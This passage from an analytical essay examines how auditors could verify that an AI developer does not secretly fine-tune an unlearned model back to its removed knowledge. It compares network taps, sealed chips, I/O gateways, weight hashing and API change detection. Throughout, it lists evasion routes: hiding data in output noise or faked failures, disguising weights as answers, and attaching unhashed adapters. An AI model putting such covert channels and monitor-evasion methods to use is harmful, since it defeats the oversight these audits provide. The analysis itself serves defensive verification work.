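
The auditor can later pick hashes at random and challenge the developer to produce the data behind them. Isolated computers inside the developer's data centre then repeat the declared work and compare the results. The developer, the auditor and a third party each provide their own machines, which release a verdict only if they agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya prefers this to designing a chip that both sides would trust, partly because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades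 trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Many of the parts exist. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt. Cankaya has written software that reproduces the calculations of a four-billion-parameter model exactly, including the rounding errors. With exact results, the auditor would not have to allow for small differences between machines.

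Other parts do not exist yet. The design needs a device that strips hidden messages out of the traffic, and the most advanced version Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch, which may not be secure enough for a treaty. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement against skilled attackers. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 per H100, which would put the example cluster's chips at $3 billion and these targets at $300 million and $30 million.

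The design is better suited to checking how developers run models than how they train them. The example run's eight chips exchange their weight updates inside one server, so a tap at the edge of the unit would miss that traffic. The tap would copy the command that started the run and any training text that came from outside. That text could be very small, since 250,000 tokens take up about a megabyte. The developer could describe it as a batch of prompts and hope the auditor never challenged it.

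That would usually carry little risk. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 successful checks give 95% confidence that the developer has misreported no more than 0.1% of its workloads. If all workloads were the same size, that 0.1% would amount to 216,000 GPU-hours on the example cluster, enough for 57,000 of the example runs. Using the relearned model on the monitored chips would be riskier, because its answers would not match those from the declared weights, but the developer could wait until the audit was over to use it.

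Cankaya aims to make cheating either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and asks readers what scale would matter. A single half-hour run could matter for a claim about dangerous biology.

Taps closer to the chips would capture more. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on an individual chip's connections would have to handle about a terabyte per second, and installing it would mean modifying some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the server. Taps between servers would be easier to install, but would again miss the traffic inside the example run's server. Data between servers could still arrive at 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep samples or process the data immediately. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody knows how to show from captured traffic that a cluster ran the declared code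 and nothing else.

If cryptography improves enough, Cankaya would replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The existing system zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself would take less than half a second at 40% MFU. Proving all of a cluster's work would therefore take well over a thousand times the cluster's computing power, and zkLLM does not cover training. Such proofs might eventually confirm a small declared run, but they are far too slow to account for all the other work.

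### A second processor beside every chip

The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, come closest to the full specification. The second processor in each enclosure would issue a signed receipt identifying the chip's input data, the operations it performed and its output. An auditor could follow the receipts from a released model back to the random numbers that pretraining started from.

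A developer could also use receipts to show that it had done no forbidden work. The receipts would cover the whole capacity of its chips, including time when they were idle or offline.

The auditor would normally see only a general statement drawn from the receipts, such as a limit on a model's training FLOP, because the receipts themselves could reveal secrets. That statement would almost certainly still be true after a relearning run. The auditor would need the more specific statement that after a given date no chip had updated any weights derived from the certified model.

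To support that statement, the second processor would need information about what the main chip was doing. In the approach that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the second processor repeats a random sample of the operations to check the declarations. They suggest making the second processor fast enough to check about 1/192 of the work of one Nvidia Blackwell chip.

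This is a far higher sampling rate than an outside auditor could afford, and it applies to every chip all the time. The relearning recipe has about 65 training steps, each of which goes through all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, making at least 5,200 layer calculations. If the developer misdescribed 1,000 of them, the processor would have a 99.5% chance of checking at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995

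But the developer could describe the arithmetic accurately and lie only about its purpose. Software would then have to recognize from the pattern of operations that the chip was updating a model's weights. Petrie and Aarne list this among the checks that engineers still have to develop.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, an early prototype took detailed power measurements, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing software that uses existing security features to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and Aarne thought that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system, which developers might deploy within two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing hardware. Building the features into new chips would take longer, and they estimated that such chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in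 frontier development.

The overhead depends mainly on how much data the system encrypts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an AI chip doing the encryption itself would use about 0.5% of its computing power to protect traffic over its standard connection to the rest of the server, 3% for its fast links to other chips, and 11% for its memory. Dedicated circuits might reduce these figures. Their rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, or 5% if regulations required it.

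For early versions, Petrie and Aarne favor putting the second processor in the network card, which connects a server to the others. This has the same weakness as a tap between servers, because a run on eight chips may send nothing through the card. To detect such a run, the processor would have to read the chips' memory directly, and they leave open how to verify those readings.

Detecting small runs also requires much stronger physical security. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verification that a developer cannot secretly tamper with many devices, but a relearning run needs only one server. If inspectors opened a random 1% of the example cluster's servers, they would have a 1% chance of choosing the one the developer had altered.

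The record of security chips is not reassuring either. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Hiding months of training on thousands of chips would require repeating such an attack thousands of times or finding one that worked remotely, but an attacker who wanted to restore one piece of knowledge to a model might need to succeed only once.

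### Proportion and abuse

Even at Cankaya's 1% target, monitoring the example cluster to find a run that costs about $11 would cost about $30 million. Petrie and colleagues think restrictions on very small computations are largely futile, because people with bad intentions can nearly always find some unmonitored chips. Baker and colleagues left small-scale work out of their scheme partly to avoid intrusion, but they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

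The price of the run is a poor guide to whether metering it is worthwhile, because the harm would come from the knowledge the run restores. The argument that metering is futile is stronger, but it applies mainly to models whose weights are already public. Someone with a few spare chips cannot fine-tune a closed model without a copy of its weights, so for closed models the auditor needs to monitor only the chips with access to the weights.

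A more serious objection is that the records could be abused. A system that identifies every forward pass also creates a permanent record of what customers asked, what researchers tried and which ideas failed. Cankaya sees an advantage in letting auditors search old records again with better software, but a government could do the same for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse. They propose requiring several major states to approve any rule, and argue that devices that only verify, and cannot shut a chip down, give states no new coercive power. They are right about direct control over the chips, but they understate the value of the records. A state that can threaten a developer can also demand its stored data, much of which might not exist without the metering.

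An audit of unlearning could avoid some of this by recording less. The auditor has to know whether anyone changed the model's weights, but doesn't need to see users' questions to find out. The developer could keep full descriptions of training jobs and delete the text of ordinary requests after a short period. But the auditor could then no longer rerun old requests to check that they were requests and not training.

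The developer and auditor could also limit the metering to clusters that hold the certified model. If the model ran on 1,000 chips, reading each counter once per second would produce 280 gigabytes per quarter, and Cankaya's cost targets would be $300,000 to $3 million. The developer could also promise not to train at all on a cluster that only answers users' requests, the situation that best suits Kimpson's monitor.

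This arrangement would be reasonable for a developer willing to keep the model off its research clusters. It would be a real burden, because researchers need copies of a model to study it and test its unlearning, and the developer would have to move that work onto metered chips. It would also have to meter every cluster with a copy from before the unlearning run, since that version still has the knowledge.

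## Runs outside the metered cluster, and tracking weights instead

A fine-tuning run that fits on one server can take place on any server, including one the auditor doesn't know about. Perfect records from the metered cluster would show only that no relearning run happened there. To do the run elsewhere, the developer needs eight chips for half an hour, a small text file and a copy of its own model. The model in the example run is 140 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive or can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 11 seconds.

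The result is even easier to move, because a LoRA run produces only an adapter, the small set of added weights. If the run adds matrices of width 16 to two of the 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in each of the model's 80 layers, the adapter holds 42 million numbers and takes up 84 megabytes. The developer could train it anywhere and load it onto any copy of the model.

Large training runs are much harder to hide. The chips in the example cluster draw about 70 megawatts, while the eight in the example run draw 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric kettles. Baker and colleagues list several ways to find a hidden cluster, such as satellite images, inspections, suppliers' documents and records of who has owned each chip. A single server would escape most of these. Baker and colleagues also cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, enough for roughly 190,000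 to 250,000 eight-chip servers. A chip register that lost track of only one server in 100,000 would still leave about two unaccounted for.

Developers can now spread some large runs over many small sites, which makes those runs harder to find too. But the runs still need thousands of chips in total, so Baker and colleagues think ownership records and whistleblowers could remain effective ways to detect them.

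### Recording what crosses the boundary

An auditor who cannot monitor every server could instead try to monitor what leaves the servers that hold the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing all of an AI data centre's outside connections through a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving.

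Data travels over a network in packets, each with a header for addressing and a payload for content. The gateway overwrites any header fields that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the developer and auditor generate together. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It hashes the payloads and sends only the hashes to the auditor, who records when they arrive. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

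As with Cankaya's network taps, the developer keeps the content and must later show that its declared work accounts for the hashes. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the auditor challenges that hash, the developer sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks that they produce the same hash.

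For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs generating 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They deliberately estimated high, allowing about 200 bytes per token.

The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. This requires guarding against portable drives, radio signals and messages sent through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others, along with undeclared chips elsewhere. The gateway also does nothing about copies of the model taken out before the gateway was running.

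It is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving, and does not directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a few bits will always get out, but argue that nearly all useful results are far too large to leak that slowly. This is reasonable for a secret training project, but less reassuring for dangerous biology, where the useful result might be a few pages of text.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Checks that rerun the model have to allow for small differences in its output, and a developer could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits per token. A much slower method is to cut answers off at chosen points and blame hardware failures. The table applies the worst-case figures to the example cluster.

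| What the developer sends out | Hidden in answers (20 megabits per second) | Hidden in faked failures (about 620 bits per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters of text | 0.004 seconds | 4 months |
| The 84-megabyte adapter | 34 seconds | 2,900 years |
| The whole 70-billion-parameter model | 16 hours | 5 million years |

Making answers exactly reproducible would close the faster channel. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

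A developer could send the weights out disguised as ordinary answers, without a hidden channel, and hope that the auditor never checked the right hash. At the traffic rate above, 140 gigabytes of weights would be one part in 2.2 million of what leaves the cluster in 90 days. An auditor who chose hashes at random would need about 6.7 million checks for a 95% chance of finding the weights.

The gateway hashes incoming data but does not limit what a developer can hide in it, so an adapter trained elsewhere could also arrive disguised as images from users. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software at 39 megabits per second and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

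### Hashing the weights

Sampling traffic, like sampling chip time, takes a great many checks to find small violations. Hashing the model's weights avoids this problem. An auditor can record the hash when it certifies an unlearned model. If the developer then trains that copy further, the hash changes, no matter how little compute the run uses.

The check is also quick. Cankaya and colleagues cite a hashing circuit that processes about 34 gigabits per second, fast enough to hash the 70-billion-parameter model in 33 seconds. *Sentry* (2025) describes a way to do the hashing on the GPUs. The method hashes each layer and then combines the results into one hash for the whole model, so an auditor who kept the layer hashes could also see which layers had changed.

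The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's answers. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer could attach a relearned adapter while the main weights file still matched its certificate. The auditor would need a list of permitted adapters with their hashes, or a rule that the server loads none. The auditor would also have to check what the server has loaded, since the file on disk may not be the one in use.

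*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check whether a provider's service runs the model it has hashed. The provider publishes a hash of its model without revealing the weights. For each answer, it also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, which takes about a kilobyte of storage per token. An auditor can then pick answers at random and check whether the hashed model would have produced those scores.

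Harmless changes alter the hash as well. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it to make its replies more polite, and each new version would need a new certificate. The auditor could repeat its tests every time or follow a chain of hashes from one version to the next.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a chain for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The chain starts from a published hash of the original model. During training, the company saves the model's state at intervals and gives the customer a hash of each saved state. The customer later picks blocks to check, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. A protected area of the company's processor recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved states, allowing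 for rounding. The system can then check that answers come from the final weights. It works with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

An auditor could take the customer's place and follow the chain from the original model to the unlearned model, then to the model in use. An undeclared run between two declared runs would break the chain, because the later run would start from weights with the wrong hash. The developer could instead present the relearning as part of a declared run, and the auditor would then have to re-execute that run to find it.

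But the developer could copy the unlearned model, retrain the copy and never hash it, and every link in the declared chain would still be valid. The developer could also keep the original model, which still has the knowledge. A matching hash shows that one copy is unchanged, but not how many other copies exist or what the developer has done to them.

If the auditor did obtain a suspicious copy, an ordinary hash would show only that it differed from the certified model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) offers a more useful test, which compares patterns in two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other. These patterns can survive common kinds of further training, so the auditor could use the test to link a retrained copy to the certified model, then check the copy for the removed knowledge.

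### Comparing the model in use with the certified one

An auditor without access to the developer's servers can still look for changes by querying the public model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over repeated requests and tests whether the averages have shifted by more than chance would explain.

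In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. In more than four months of monitoring 189 commercial services, the method flagged 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers contacted confirmed a change.

LoRA changes were much harder to detect. On a model with half a billion parameters, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights only about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. The relearning runs that Das and Roy tested took 100 steps or fewer. But Chauvin and colleagues used a very low learning rate, and a run that restores knowledge would probably change the model more.

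In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned probabilities. For the rest, they search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model alternates between the two tokens, but even a slight change to the weights can make it return the same one every time. Given one model with a single step of fine-tuning and one without, their test gives the changed model the higher score 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

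It found eight lasting changes across 53 commercial services over 23 days. One occurred when the provider replaced a seven-billion-parameter model with a different one twice the size, according to its public changelog.

An auditor can use these tests to detect that something has changed, but not to identify what. New chips or software can also shift a model's answers, so comparing the public service with a certified copy on the auditor's own machines could raise false alarms. It would be better for the auditor to record the service's answers at certification and compare later answers with those. A developer might also recognize the test prompts and send them to the certified model. If the developer uses the relearned copy only internally, the public model's answers won't change.

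### Preventing other copies

Neither hashes nor questions can reveal a private copy, so a stricter approach is to make private copies useless. The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. The developer could still copy the 140 gigabytes of encrypted weights, but could not fine-tune them on an ordinary server.

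Petrie and colleagues suggest that unmonitored chips matter less if frontier models cannot run on them. This protection would have to begin before the developer made any unencrypted copy, ideally at the start of pretraining. It would do little for a model that already exists, since the auditor would have to trust the developer's claim that it had deleted the older copies.

### What staff might reveal

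People may know about copies of the model that no instrument can find. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the auditor, where they could read the developer's declarations about their own work and report anything false. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the developer could not identify a whistleblower by a longer visit. Even an engineer who did not know about a relearning run could notice that the declarations omitted a server or a stored copy.

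Whistleblowing works best when many people know about the violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 94% if 287 people know and 3% if three people know.

With one engineer working alone, the chance that someone reports a violation is 1%, or less if the developer chose someone loyal. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation may leave fewer people involved in AI development, and therefore fewer who could report a violation.

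Interviews are more likely to uncover later use of the restored model than the fine-tuning run itself. If the developer uses the model in a product or a research programme, more people will work with it, and some may notice that it answers questions the certified model could not. An auditor could ask staff which versions of the model they use, where they store them and whether any version has the removed knowledge. If the restored copy stays on one engineer's drive, interviews with other staff will not reveal it.
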